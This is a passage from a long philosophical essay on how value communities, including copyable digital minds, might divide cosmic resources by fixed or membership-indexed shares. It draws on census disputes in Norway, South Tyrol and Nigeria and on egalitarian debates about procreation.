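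Bostrom and Shulman answer that two beings can have the same moral status and still deserve different treatment. One of their examples is a limit on the political power of copies that somebody mass-produced illegally. The limit would discourage such copying and reduce its effects. So vote-sharing needn't violate either principle. But the argument for it then rests entirely on incentives, and the copies who lose voting power didn't choose to be copies. Most people would object to giving a child half a vote because the parents had broken a limit on births.

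The parties could give copies full votes once they had diverged from the original. But in a deal that lasts for centuries, an owner could easily wait 20 or 50 years for that to happen. A test of divergence would also be easy to cheat, because an owner could make copies that differ in their tastes and hobbies but agree on everything the owner cares about.

A deal among value communities can avoid this problem in a way that a democracy of individuals can't. The parties can fix each community's share and give every member, copied or not, an equal voice within their community. Other communities then lose nothing when members of community A copy themselves. Members of A who don't copy themselves end up with a smaller voice in its affairs, but their community could prevent this. It would have to agree on an internal limit before anyone started copying.

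The Effective Altruism Forum post also points out that the substrate principle protects less than its name suggests, because it compares only beings with the same conscious experience. Someone who believes that nothing without biological neurons can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny that digital minds have any interests. In a deal with indexed shares, B could sincerely hold this view of all of A's copies, and would also have a strong financial reason to hold it.

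### Political rights for minds that can be copied

Recent writers disagree about whether AI systems should have votes, partly because they have different kinds of system in mind. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes Emma, a hypothetical AI with a cognitive makeup like an ordinary adult human's. Laws and economic arrangements affect her wellbeing, but she can't vote, own property or make contracts, and her developer prevents her from forming political views. On this account, she has much the same interest in taking part as anyone else, and excluding her looks like wrongful disenfranchisement.

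*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) discusses legal persons such as corporations, which can sue but can't vote. If corporations could vote, the people in charge of them would have several votes each. A digital mind whose owner chose its opinions is more like such a corporation than like Emma. But a copy could resemble both, with real interests of its own and opinions that its owner selected. Denying that copy a vote would wrong it, even though granting the vote would reward the owner.

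*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that one person, one vote presupposes that people are separate and easy to count, while a system that can copy itself and merge with its copies at will may have no clear number of persons. It still holds that such persons could cooperate with humans on fair terms. Its argument about counting supports sharing a claim among copies, because dividing a fixed weight doesn't require knowing how many persons there are. If two copies merge, their weights add up, and the total stays the same.

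A society could also protect digital minds without giving them a claim on shared resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for rights against interference, including rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. It warns that some other rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. An indexed deal that gave a million more minds equal shares would take a great deal from everyone else, whereas giving those minds a right not to be tortured would take little.

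Full political equality seems unlikely to come quickly. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) forecast public opinion ten years after the first digital mind is created. Their median forecast was that half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30% would support civil rights beyond that. Only 50 people answered these questions, and they disagreed widely. If they are roughly right, the first agreements might exclude copies from the count. This would prevent communities from competing for weight by copying minds, but it would leave many minds without a claim, and they might later have the power to demand one.

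### A fixed share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom's own compromise gives each side a fixed share of resources, regardless of headcount. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to "super-beneficiaries" (digital minds that get far more wellbeing from each unit of resources than humans do), and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second. They suggest it may be more than 90% as good for ordinary humans as having everything, because an economy of digital minds would be so much richer than today's. Both sides should therefore prefer the compromise to a gamble between the extremes, as long as no one yet knows who will have the power to decide.

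Humanity's 0.01% is a fixed share, so copying digital minds doesn't change it. If shares were indexed to membership, 10 billion humans would fall to 0.01% once there were about 100 trillion digital minds, 14 doublings after the two populations were equal, and their share would keep falling. A contest for members could also leave humanity with 0.01% if new humans cost 9,999 times as much as copies, but humanity would then have spent nearly all of that share on the contest. Even a tiny fixed share can therefore be worth much more than a share of the same size that has to be defended.

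The 90% figure is the least secure part of the argument. The Effective Altruism Forum post notes that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they reached it. They presumably assume that extra resources do little for people who are already very rich. The post adds that Bostrom had earlier suggested that advanced technology might give humans new and expensive ways to live extremely well. The compromise suits only humans who can get what they want from a small fraction of the universe.

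Bostrom and Shulman later listed several larger or smaller minimum shares, for which they think the case is plausible but progressively weaker: everybody should have access to a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and humanity as it exists when the deal starts should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. The 10% is a fixed share, a thousand times the size of the earlier one, whereas the quadrillionth is promised to each person. For 8 billion people it adds up to less than a thousandth of a percent of the universe, but if "everybody" includes copies, a quadrillion of them would be entitled to everything. A per-person promise is therefore safe only if the agreement limits who can come to count as a person.

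Even a fixed share needs protection against a majority that no longer wants to honour it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to preserve the arrangement. The same method would produce voting clones, so whoever controlled it could use it to break the agreement as easily as to keep it. Many people would also object to engineering a child's loyalties before birth. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there is no natural default, and could perhaps do so without the inner conflict that such engineering might cause in a human. Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties could build one together, but this would fail if one could hide a flaw from the other.

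### Copying before the deal

Fixed shares remove the incentive to copy after the parties have signed, but copying beforehand might still help a community negotiate a larger share. A classic result in bargaining theory suggests that it would. In John Nash's solution, two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each would have without a deal. Other versions give one party's gain a larger exponent, so that it counts for more. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that these unequal versions are exactly the ones that arise from Nash's equal version when each party consists of some number of identical bargainers.

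Suppose A has p identical members, B has q, they divide V units, and nobody gets anything without a deal. If the members of each community enjoy its gain in common, the product contains A's gain p times and B's gain q times:

u_A^p × u_B^q, where u_A + u_B = V.

Suppose communities A and B, with p and q members, divide a total gain V into u_A and u_B, and every member bargains separately. If each member values its community's whole gain, the Nash product is u_A^p × u_B^q, which is largest when u_A = pV/(p + q). If the members instead divide their community's gain equally among themselves, the product is (u_A/p)^p × (u_B/q)^q, which is largest at the same point. So A's bargained share is its fraction of all the bargainers, the same as an indexed share. A mind facing one opponent gets half, but if it makes 98 copies of itself before the talks begin, its side gets 99%.

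But in some models of bargaining, adding members doesn't help a party. Kalai also proposed a solution in which each party's gain is proportional to the most it could get. According to a review of *Replication invariance of bargaining solutions*, replicas as Kalai defined them bring no advantage under that solution, but this result no longer holds if they can divide their party's gain among themselves however they like. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α, so that power is proportional to headcount when α = 1, as in Kalai's result, and doesn't depend on size when α = 0.

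Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining* models the negotiation between two groups as a sequence of moves that each group must ratify. In their model, what a group gets in total doesn't depend on its size, but it rises with the majority the group requires for ratification. A community in that position would gain more by requiring a larger majority than by adding members. None of these models includes the other things copies could do, such as working or fighting for a community, which would probably strengthen its position whatever form the talks took.

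The date of the agreement therefore matters a great deal. If the parties sign before copying becomes easy, they can base fixed shares on a count that no community has had much reason to inflate. If they wait, any community that expects headcount to matter will copy its members before signing, and fixed shares will then preserve the inflated counts for as long as the agreement lasts. The parties could still use a count from before the copying began, but the community that had copied the most would have the least reason to agree to it.

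## Counting members in the future

An indexed share requires a new membership count at every recalculation, whereas a fixed share based on headcount requires only one good count. The parties have to agree on who belongs to each community, when to count them and who counts them. Governments have made mistakes on each of these points even when counting people with bodies and addresses. A value community is harder to count because its members may have nothing in common except their values.

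### What makes someone a member

A deal could accept several kinds of evidence of membership, and each invites its own errors and its own kind of cheating.

| Evidence of membership | Likely errors | Likely manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | careless answers, and people who fit no category | false declarations in return for a benefit |
| Descent | includes descendants who have dropped the values, omits converts | invented ancestry |
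| Enrolment on the community's list | keeps people who have left, omits believers who never signed up | padding the list, or purging it |
| Observed practice | includes people who act from habit, omits private believers | staged practice |
| Test of belief | fails sincere members who can't explain their values | coaching, and control over the test |

Counting members by descent suits value communities worst. Suppose a tenth of every generation gives up its parents' values for good, and all families are the same size. After ten generations, only about 35% of the founders' descendants still hold the founders' values, but a count by descent includes every descendant and leaves out every convert.

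What people say about themselves can also differ from what they do. *Contested Numbers* (Serra and Jerven, 2021) mentions communities in southern Mali that told colonial census takers in the 1940s and 1950s that they were Muslim, while largely keeping their indigenous religious practices. An observer would have classified them differently, but people can also mislead observers by changing what they see. One man told the researchers that residents of Lagos Island vandalised public taps shortly before Nigeria's 1963 census. He said some also put tombstones back on a playground that had once been a cemetery, to make the area seem to need more amenities. This is one person's account, partly from his father, and the aim was to get public services rather than to gain members. But a community could similarly fill its temples on the day of an inspection.

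A test of belief comes closest to measuring what the deal is about, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the test. Such tests may become practical for digital minds, since Bostrom and Shulman expect that people will eventually be able to inspect the motivations of AIs, and perhaps those of humans. They also warn that an AI could violate someone's privacy just by building an accurate model of their inner thoughts. An owner who knows what the test measures can also build minds that pass it.

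The parties also have to decide who has the final say on whether someone is a member. A community with a pooled, indexed share gains by adding names, while members who divide a fixed share per head gain by removing them. Requiring both the person and the community to confirm each membership would stop communities from listing people against their will and outsiders from joining uninvited. It wouldn't prevent false memberships that benefit both, as happened with Iceland's Zuists and their recruits.

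### Oslo's Catholic register

In Norway, where religious communities receive grants for each member, the Catholic diocese of Oslo kept the national list of Catholics. According to The Local's *Norway's Catholic Church fined for fraud over membership* (2016), prosecutors accused the diocese of searching telephone directories between 2011 and 2014 for immigrants whose names suggested they came from Catholic countries, and adding them to the list, sometimes without their knowledge. NewsInEnglish.no's *Catholic Church appeals reimbursement claim* reports that the church registered 65,500 new members between 2010 and 2014 and used disputed methods for 56,500 of them, or 86%. The church received NOK 105.4 million in 2014.

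*Catholics ordered to repay state funding* (NewsInEnglish.no) reports that a court ordered the diocese to repay around NOK 40 million. The diocese appealed and lost, and in 2019 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case. By then the bill was around NOK 100 million, according to *Catholics must pay for fraud* (NewsInEnglish.no, 2019). In a separate criminal case, an Oslo court fined the diocese NOK 2 million for lack of control, according to *Norway* (AgenSIR). The court acquitted a former manager of serious fraud, although prosecutors had sought 18 months in prison (NewsInEnglish.no, 2017).

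The diocese argued in its defence that Norway probably has far more Catholics than its register shows. That may be true, in which case a list of people who sign up would understate the community. But guessing from surnames is a poor way to find the rest. NewsInEnglish.no cites a newspaper report that some Buddhists had found themselves on the Catholic list, and a community that gains from every name has little reason to correct such mistakes. If the state had asked everyone on the list to confirm their membership, it would have caught most of the false entries, but it would also have lost some believers who don't answer letters.

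Norwegian taxpayers paid for the extra names, but under an indexed share of a fixed stock, extra names would reduce the other communities' shares. If A and B have 50 members each and divide 1,000 units, 50 false names raise A's share from 500 units to 667 and reduce B's from 500 to 333. B would therefore have good reason to audit A's list, but the same reason to challenge A's genuine members.

### South Tyrol's language declarations

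Residents of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, declare their own language group. The province divides public jobs and funding among German, Italian and Ladin speakers in proportion to their numbers, and Agence Bretagne Presse reports that people have also applied for social housing based on their declared group. In the 2024 language census, 68.61% declared for the German group, 26.98% for the Italian and 4.41% for the Ladin, according to Carlà, Engl and colleagues (2025) in *Autonomy Report*. The proportions among the roughly 44,000 public employees in 2023 were similar, with 68.3% in the German group, 28.3% in the Italian and 3.4% in the Ladin.

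The system gives people a reason to declare falsely, though not necessarily for the largest group. For example, suppose 140 people apply for 70 jobs in the German quota and 81 apply for 27 in the Italian one. An Italian speaker who also speaks German can then raise their chance of a job from one in three to about one in two by declaring for the German group. In another year, declaring for the Italian group might give the better chance.

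Carlà and colleagues list opportunistic declarations among the main past concerns about the system. Their frequency is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what a person would have declared without the benefit. The groups' shares have changed by less than a percentage point since 2011, when they were 69.41%, 26.06% and 4.53% (Eurac Research, 2022). This makes a large movement into any one group unlikely, but false declarations in opposite directions could cancel out.

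South Tyrol has since separated the count of each group from individuals' claims to benefits. Residents now make two declarations. The anonymous one sets the size of each group's quota, while courts keep the personal one on file for people to use when they apply for a job. Gregorio Gobbi, a former official at the provincial statistics institute, told Carlà and colleagues that the criticism about opportunism no longer applies to the anonymous count. He is right that a person gains nothing from a false anonymous declaration, but people can still make a false personal declaration to get a job.

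Value communities could also count their members anonymously, which would help with other problems besides false declarations. If A pools its share, it needs to know how many members it has but not who they are, so people could declare their allegiance by secret ballot. A would have little reason to pay for converts, because it couldn't check whether they had declared for A, and members could leave without risking the shunning that worried some of Norway's judges. The Zuists couldn't have promised refunds to people they couldn't identify. However, A couldn't keep out people who falsely claim to share its values, or use the count to divide its share per head.

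A declaration also has to offer the right options. South Tyrol has never let people declare themselves multilingual. Those who feel they belong to no group may "aggregate" themselves to one, and are then counted as members. Poggeschi (2008), in *Quota system, census and declaration of Affiliation to linguistic group*, notes that Italy's Constitutional Court has largely upheld the quotas, but that foreigners who become citizens still have to choose one of the three groups (Italian, German or Ladin). Eurac Research's *Multilingualism* describes a newcomer, Mariam, whose native language was neither Italian nor German and who had only heard about Ladin.

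### Two allegiances, schisms and mergers

Many people would belong to more than one value community. Suppose 30 of 100 people belong only to A, 20 belong to both A and B, and 50 belong only to C. If everyone has to choose one community, C gets 50%, and the split between A and B depends on what the 20 choose. If each of the 20 counts as half a member of each community, A gets 40%, B gets 10% and C gets 50%. But if they count as full members of both, the total rises to 120, and C's share falls to 41.7% even though its membership hasn't changed. A and B could then gain more by enrolling each other's members. Splitting each person's weight among their communities prevents this, just as vote-sharing prevents people from gaining votes by copying themselves.

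Indexed shares also handle schisms and mergers easily. If A's 50 members split into groups of 30 and 20, the groups receive 300 and 200 of the 1,000 units. If they reunite, they receive 500 again. Under fixed shares, somebody has to decide which group is still A.

Scottish Presbyterians fought over this question after the Free Church of Scotland voted 643 to 27 in 1900 to merge with another church. A small minority refused and claimed all of the Free Church's property, arguing that the majority had abandoned the church's founding principles. In 1904 the House of Lords tied the claim to the original doctrine and ruled for the minority, which then owned far more churches and colleges than it could use. The next year Parliament set up a commission to divide the property, and most of it went to the merged church. Parliament gave much more weight than the judges had to where the members had gone,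 and an indexed share would have followed them from the start.

The same problem arises without a schism if a community keeps its name while its values change. Suppose A received half of the galaxies to leave them untouched, and 500 years later all its members want to settle them. These members can argue that people who reflect for five centuries may well learn something, and that punishing them for changing their minds rewards dogmatism. They can also point out that any test of doctrine would need a judge, probably one from outside the community.

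The best reply appeals to the reason the other parties signed. In Forethought's example, the majority and the utilitarians could trade because they wanted different galaxies. If the utilitarians' heirs come to share the majority's values, the trade no longer serves its purpose. But letting the other parties cancel a share when its holders' values change would give them a reason to accuse the holders of changing their values. A safer rule might let a community change its values only by a large majority, and let dissenters leave with their portion of the share.

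A community can also change when newcomers take it over. If A holds a fixed 500 units and has shrunk to ten members who decide by majority, eleven people who join under false pretences can control all 500 units. Membership rules for fixed shares therefore need some protection against sudden arrivals. South Tyrol requires four years of residence in the region before people can vote in provincial elections, partly to prevent sudden immigration from altering the political balance. A similar delay for A would slow infiltration, though a community willing to wait could still take over.

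### The date of the count

The parties could avoid later counts by forecasting membership at signing. Each community would receive a fixed share based on the number of members it is likely to have in, say, a century. Fast-growing communities would get some credit for growth, and no community could raise its share afterwards by adding members. The main weakness of this approach is that the forecast could be wrong.

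Tillin and colleagues estimated that India's lower house would need roughly 775 seats to match the projected population of 2026 without any state losing seats. In 2019 Milan Vaishnav, one of the same researchers, and Jamie Hintson had arrived at 848. The estimates differ mainly because the newer analysis used a population projection for Kerala that was about 4 million higher.

The method they used, Webster's, divides each state's population by a common number of people per seat and rounds to the nearest whole number. Kerala has 20 seats and keeps them only if the division gives at least 19.5, so the number of people per seat can be at most

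Kerala's population / 19.5.

The older analysis used about 1,665,000 people per seat, which implies a population of roughly 32.5 million for Kerala. The newer one used about 1,856,500, which implies 36.2 million. Every other state receives seats at Kerala's ratio of people per seat, so revising the population forecast for a state with under 3% of India's people changed the size of the whole house by 73 seats. An agreement that guarantees no community will lose anything is likely to be just as sensitive to the forecast for its slowest-growing member.

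The older projection came from government figures published in 2006, which the researchers had adjusted for the 2011 census, and the newer one came from figures published in 2020. So forecasts for a single state less than 20 years ahead can differ by more than a tenth, and India hasn't finished the census that would show which was closer. Value communities would be much harder to forecast, because they can also gain members by conversion or copying.

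Counting actual members avoids forecasting, but if the date is known in advance, a community could run a billion digital minds for that day alone. If the parties instead pick a random day of the year, the community has a 1 in 365 chance of getting credit for all of them. If they average membership over the year, the billion minds count as about 2.7 million. Both methods give the community the same expected credit, but a random date makes everyone's share depend on luck. Averaging avoids this but requires records for the whole year.

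### Nigeria's censuses of 1962 and 1963

In newly independent Nigeria, population determined each region's seats in the federal parliament and affected its share of federal money. The regional governments, which stood to gain from high numbers, helped run the 1962 census. The table shows figures from Serra and Jerven in millions. It includes the Mid-West, which split from the West in 1963, in the West throughout.

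| Region | 1952–53 | 1962 (cancelled) | 1963 (accepted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.8 (55%) | 22.0 (49%) | 29.8 (54%) |
| East | 7.2 (24%) | 12.3 (27%) | 12.4 (22%) |
| West | 6.1 (20%) | 10.5 (23%) | 12.8 (23%) |
| Lagos | 0.3 (1%) | 0.5 (1%) | 0.7 (1%) |
| Total | 30.4 | 45.3 | 55.7 |

The North would have lost its majority under the 1962 figures. The federal census officer rejected them, mainly because the East seemed to have grown too fast and the West had sent in returns for only 5 of its 62 divisions. The government cancelled the count and gave the next one to a new board, which included United Nations experts and representatives of every region. Almost 150,000 enumerators worked over four days in November 1963, and inspectors from other regions joined them in a sample of areas.

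They counted 60.05 million people. The board compared this with the sample estimates and an earlier count of houses, and the official total came down to 55.67 million. Even this was almost certainly too high. Country Studies' *Census History* calculates that it implies growth of 5.8% a year since the previous census and calls this "virtually impossible". The 1991 census, which found 88.5 million people according to the National Population Commission's *Census Enumeration*, also suggests that the 1963 total was too high. Growth from 1953 to 1991 averaged about 2.8% a year, but growth from the 1963 total to the 1991 one would have averaged only 1.7%.

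Inflated totals change communities' shares only when communities inflate by different percentages, as they did in Nigeria. Within about 18 months the North's figure rose by 7.8 million, or 35%, while the East's barely changed, and the East's share fell from 27% to 22%. The North's new share was close to its share in 1952–53, so the shares may have been more accurate than the totals. But Harold Smith, a former colonial official, later claimed that the British had inflated the North's figure in the 1950s too, a claim others dispute.

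The new safeguards didn't produce agreement. Michael Okpara, the premier of the East, said that officials in the North had known in advance which areas were in the sample, which should have been secret, and that enumerators there had counted people they never saw. By his figures, 43% of the North's census districts failed at least one statistical test, compared with 27% of the East's and 57% of the West's, although he accused the North of the most serious inflation. Ahmadu Bello, the premier of the North, accused the East of refusing to revise figures that failed the tests. Enumerators could not enter the homes of secluded Muslim women, and Bello argued that this would make the count too low, not too high.

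The East sued the federal government, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case. A 1973 census counted 79.8 million people, and the government cancelled that one too after new allegations that the numbers were inflated. Nigeria had no accepted count between 1963 and 1991, so it based its planning on projections from a disputed total. Lebanon has stopped counting. Parties who write an indexed share into a contract may face similar problems if each recalculation needs a count that those who would lose share can block.

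Better equipment helps with only some of the problems of counting members. Nigeria's 2006 census used satellite maps, machine-readable forms and a fingerprint system to detect people who had been counted twice. It also left out questions on ethnicity and religion, but the results were still controversial. An agreement that sets value communities' shares by membership couldn't leave out the question of which community each person belongs to.

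A small sample may be easier to protect than a full census. Gobbi thinks a sample would be enough for South Tyrol's quotas, and the mathematics supports this view. With a random sample of 10,000 people, the margin of error for a group of 27% is about 0.9 percentage points, or 9 units out of 1,000. Each community could send inspectors to watch 10,000 interviews, but not 10 billion. This protection would work only if the sample stayed secret until the interviews began.

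### What to count when minds are digital

Each human body counts as one member, but a digital mind can pause, run at different speeds and exist in many copies at once, so the parties also have to choose what counts as one member. Bostrom and Shulman say the quantity of conscious experience can vary separately with the number of copies, the number of repetitions and subjective duration. On their view, running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, while running it in half the time produces the same experience.

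Suppose three communities divide a stock according to one year's records.

- A has 100 unrelated minds that run all year at human speed. Their design is old and needs 20 processors per mind.
- B has 900 instances of a single mind. Each runs for a tenth of the year at human speed, and B runs 90 at a time, on 90 processors.
- C has 10 unrelated minds that run all year at 100 times human speed, using 100 processors each.

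| Unit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 9.9% | 89.1% | 1.0% |
| Distinct persons, with copies counted as one | 90.1% | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| Running time by the clock | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% |
| Subjective time | 8.4% | 7.6% | 84.0% |
| Processors | 64.7% | 2.9% | 32.4% |

For each community, some unit for counting members gives it most of the stock or close to half, so the communities would be unlikely to agree on a unit once they knew what kind of minds they had. Each unit also affects what communities build. Counting instances rewards making short-lived copies. Counting running time removes that incentive but rewards running minds very slowly, since a thousand minds at a thousandth of human speed might need no more hardware than one at human speed.

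Processors are the easiest unit to inspect, but counting them rewards wasteful designs such as A's. It also turns the index into a measure of wealth, because a community can spend its share on hardware and receive a larger share next time.

Subjective time seems the best measure if the purpose is to support as much good experience as possible. But each of C's minds would then count as 100 humans, and most humans would refuse to sign such an agreement. For votes, it seems more suitable to count distinct persons, for the same reason that copies would share votes. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances might share rights and responsibilities, since they can be more alike than a human and their younger self decades earlier. But copies diverge, and nobody has a sharp test for when one person has become two, so the parties would have to pick an arbitrary threshold.

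### False identities and proof of personhood

A community might also report minds that don't exist. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, a network can't prevent one participant from posing as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. One defence is to make every identity solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that a single computer can't do the work of many. But an attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as 1,000 participants. If the puzzles are set at different times, the same attacker can solve them one after another and pass as any number of participants.

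Distance would make it hard to count members across galaxies. Signals take about 2.5 million years to travel between the Milky Way and the nearest large galaxy, so nobody could run a simultaneous test in both and compare the results soon afterwards. The parties would have to rely on an authority in each galaxy that every side trusts, and Nigeria's experience suggests that such an authority is hard to find.

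False identities need different treatment from real copies. Removing a real copy from the count may deprive someone of a vote or a livelihood, while removing a false identity harms nobody because there is no mind behind it. False identities are also likely to appear first, because they are very easy to invent and a real copy needs hardware to run on.

Proof-of-personhood systems try to give each human exactly one credential without revealing who they are. The best-known one, World, co-founded by OpenAI head Sam Altman, scans people's irises and refuses a second credential to anyone whose iris it has already recorded. It has faced legal action over consent. In January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority barred the company behind World from paying people for scans, because payment could interfere with their free choice, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data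 it had collected there. Government identity systems can also limit people to one credential each, but their users must trust the government that issues it.

An iris scan can show that a credential belongs to a new human body, but it can't show what that person values or prevent them from selling the credential. It also excludes every digital mind, including real copies with interests of their own. Counting digital minds would require inspectors with access to the hardware, who could confirm that a program was running and how fast. Deciding whether the program had a mind would require a theory of consciousness, and the communities might disagree about that as deeply as they do about values.

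## Whether new members bring a new claim

Even a perfect count of members would not determine what each member is owed. Suppose community A's members have many children because they like large families, not because they want to raise A's share, and all the children hold A's values. A grows from 50 members to 150 while B stays at 50, and the two still divide 1,000 units. If each community gets a fixed half and divides it equally among its members, each member of A has 3.33 units and each member of B has 10. If shares are indexed to membership, everyone has 5. A's children can object to fixed shares because they have a third of what B's children have, through no choice of their own, while B's members can object to indexing because they lost half of what they had when other people decided to have children.

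### Equal claims at any date

The argument for indexing is that nobody made the galaxies, so nobody has a better claim to them than anyone else. The size of a person's claim doesn't depend on when they were born or into which community. Each person should therefore have an equal portion, and a community's share should be the sum of its members' portions, as it is under indexing.

The premise that date of birth makes no difference to a person's claim is attractive in individual cases. Alaska's cut-off for Native shareholders treated siblings differently by year of birth, and the best defence of it is the practical one that a list has to end somewhere. But if date of birth makes no difference, indexing isn't enough. Suppose people use galaxies up, the stock is 1,000 units, and ten generations of 100 people will live one after another. Each of the 1,000 people then has a claim to 1 unit, so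 the first generation may use only 100 units. An indexed share instead divides the whole stock among the people alive at the reference date, so the first generation gets 10 units each and may leave nothing. Indexing makes people equal only to others who are alive at the same time, and the parties would need a separate rule about saving to protect later generations.

The premise about the stock is strong for galaxies but weaker for anything people produce. Also, if the parties set their first shares by wealth or bargaining strength rather than headcount, A can't appeal to equal claims only once it has started to grow. It would have to say that the original division was unfair too.

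Converts fit the argument better than children do. Someone who leaves B for A adds no new claim to the total, because B already holds a portion it received for them. Under fixed shares, the people who stay in B divide that portion among themselves, though they seem to have done nothing to deserve it.

### The costs of a choice

The argument for fixed shares is that a community chooses to add members, and those who make a choice should bear its consequences. On this view, the community can meet the newcomers' claims from its own share, so other communities owe the newcomers nothing.

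Communities rarely choose to add children, though. Couples make that choice, and some pregnancies are unplanned. In the example, every one of A's 50 founders falls from 10 units to 3.33, whether or not they had children. Suppose ten of the founders had all 100 children. If A shielded the other 40 founders from the loss, they would keep 10 units each, and the parents and children would share the remaining 100 units, or 0.91 each. Confining the loss more closely to the people who chose to have children therefore leaves those children with less. The premise that a community chooses to add members is much more plausible for copies of digital minds, where one owner may decide on every copy.

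Whether A's own share can meet the newcomers' claims depends on what the newcomers have a claim to. If each person is entitled to enough for a good life, and 1 unit is enough, A can support 500 members before anyone goes short. If A started with 50 members and grew by 1% a year, it would take about 230 years to reach 500. But if each person is entitled to as much as anyone else, A's fixed half falls short as soon as A is larger than B. Much of the disagreement between the two arguments is about whether justice requires equality or only that everybody has enough.

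The newcomers have a good reply to the argument from choice, because they chose nothing. The principle that people should bear the consequences of their choices might justify a smaller portion for A's parents, but A's children had no more choice than B's children, who have three times as much. A defender of fixed shares can answer that A's children should complain to their parents, who had them knowing what they could offer. That may be right about who is to blame, but it doesn't help the children if the parents have nothing left to give. Either the children go short or outsiders give up resources because of a decision they didn't make. Anyone who finds both outcomes unacceptable is pushed towards limits on having children, which most people would find worse than either.

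The founders' consent doesn't settle the matter either. A's founders could accept a risk of smaller portions for themselves, but their children didn't sign anything. Perhaps A agreed to a fixed 60% instead of an indexed half because it expected to grow. The founders then got a larger initial share in exchange for the risk, and if they used up the extra, their children bear the risk without it. B's children didn't sign either, and B will say that they shouldn't lose what their parents bargained for.

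### Who pays for a child's claim

Egalitarian philosophers have argued about nearly the same question within a single society, asking who has to give something up if a child is born with a claim to an equal share.

Eric Rakowski, in *Equal Justice* (1991), starts from an equal division among the people present and holds that anyone born later is entitled to at least as much as they received. He thinks the parents must supply the child's share because they decided to have the child, and that it would be unfair to take it from everybody else. Where people can produce more, parents can earn what they owe, but people can't produce more galaxies. A couple with 20 units can leave 10 to each of two children, but not to each of three.

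Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argued in *Rights, Equality and Procreation* (1995) that a theory of equal resources such as Ronald Dworkin's can treat parents asymmetrically. Justice may require a tax on parents whose children leave others worse off, yet it needn't require others to subsidise parents whose children benefit everyone. They returned to the subject in *Equality of resources and procreative justice* (2004), published in a volume of essays on Dworkin that includes his replies. Fixed shares produce a similar asymmetry, since B's members contribute nothing to raising A's newcomers but gain if the newcomers' output goes into the common stock. A's members might reasonably object that anyone held responsible for the costs of a child should also get credit for the benefits.

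In *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, Vallentyne (2002) defends just two special duties. Parents owe their children a life worth living, and they owe it to everyone else to ensure that their children don't violate other people's rights or make them worse off by affecting their "equality rights and duties". The children may be entitled to more than a life worth living, since they could have ordinary claims of justice on the whole society. But if meeting those claims leaves B's members with less, the parents in A have to make up the difference.

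Hillel Steiner comes closest to indexing shares to membership. He argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that everybody has an equal claim to the value of the world's natural resources, and that whoever holds more than an equal portion owes the excess to a global fund. A new child becomes another claimant on the fund, which slightly lowers everybody's portion. In other work, Vallentyne also defends the view that natural resources belong to everyone in some egalitarian way. So two people can agree that the galaxies are common property and still disagree about whether parents must compensate others for diluting their shares.

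| Writer | Does the newcomer have an equal claim? | Who bears the cost? | Nearest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakowski | yes | the parents | fixed |
| Casal and Williams | yes, on Dworkin's theory | the parents, if the child leaves others worse off | fixed |
| Vallentyne | yes, as a matter of general justice | the parents, who must compensate others | fixed |
| Steiner | yes, to natural resources | everyone with more than an equal portion | indexed |

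None of them denies that a newcomer has a claim, but they disagree about who should meet it. The case for fixed shares depends on the view that the parents should.

That is also a problem for fixed shares, because they place the burden on the whole community rather than on the parents. When some members of A have children, fixed shares reduce the portion of a childless member of A but not that of a childless member of B, although neither had anything to do with it. Holding the same values as someone doesn't make a person responsible for their children. A's childless members might have encouraged large families, or could have pressed for a different division within A, but that would justify only part of the reduction. Rakowski's argument supports placing the burden on the parents, whichever community they belong to, more than it supports a fixed share for each community.

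Some people will want to distinguish between children whose parents wanted them anyway and children born to raise a community's share. The parties would then have to judge parents' motives. *Do Motives Matter?* defends a principle under which a liberal state may not pronounce on people's reasons for having children unless acting on those reasons predictably and reliably harms what others are entitled to as a matter of justice. This exception can't decide between fixed and membership-indexed shares, because the births harm B's entitlement only if B was already entitled to a fixed half.

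### People who exist because of the rule

So far the examples have kept A's growth the same under both rules, but the choice of rule could affect how many people are born. Suppose that under fixed shares A would grow to 100 members, who would have 5 units each, while B's 50 members would have 10. Under indexing A has more reason to grow and reaches 250 members, so everyone in both communities has 3.33 units. Indexing has made people equal, but everyone has less than the worst-off would have had under fixed shares. It has also led to 150 people existing who otherwise wouldn't. Total utilitarians may count that as a large gain if the lives are good, while people who don't think the number of happy people matters will count only the loss from smaller shares.

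The rule also affects which people are born. Anything that changes when couples conceive changes which children they have, so over several generations a share rule would probably lead to almost entirely different people being born. A member of A born 300 years after the signing can't easily say that fixed shares made them worse off than indexing would have, because under indexing they would almost certainly never have been born. If their life is worth living, it is hard to find anyone whom the choice harmed. Derek Parfit made this difficulty famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he called it the non-identity problem.

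This weakens complaints about the original choice, but not about what happens afterwards. Once the person exists, B can transfer units to them or refuse, and they will be the same person either way. Their claim is then like any other claim by someone with little on someone with more. B's heirs may therefore act unfairly by insisting on fixed shares, even if the founders wronged nobody by choosing them.

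### One claim per person or one per community

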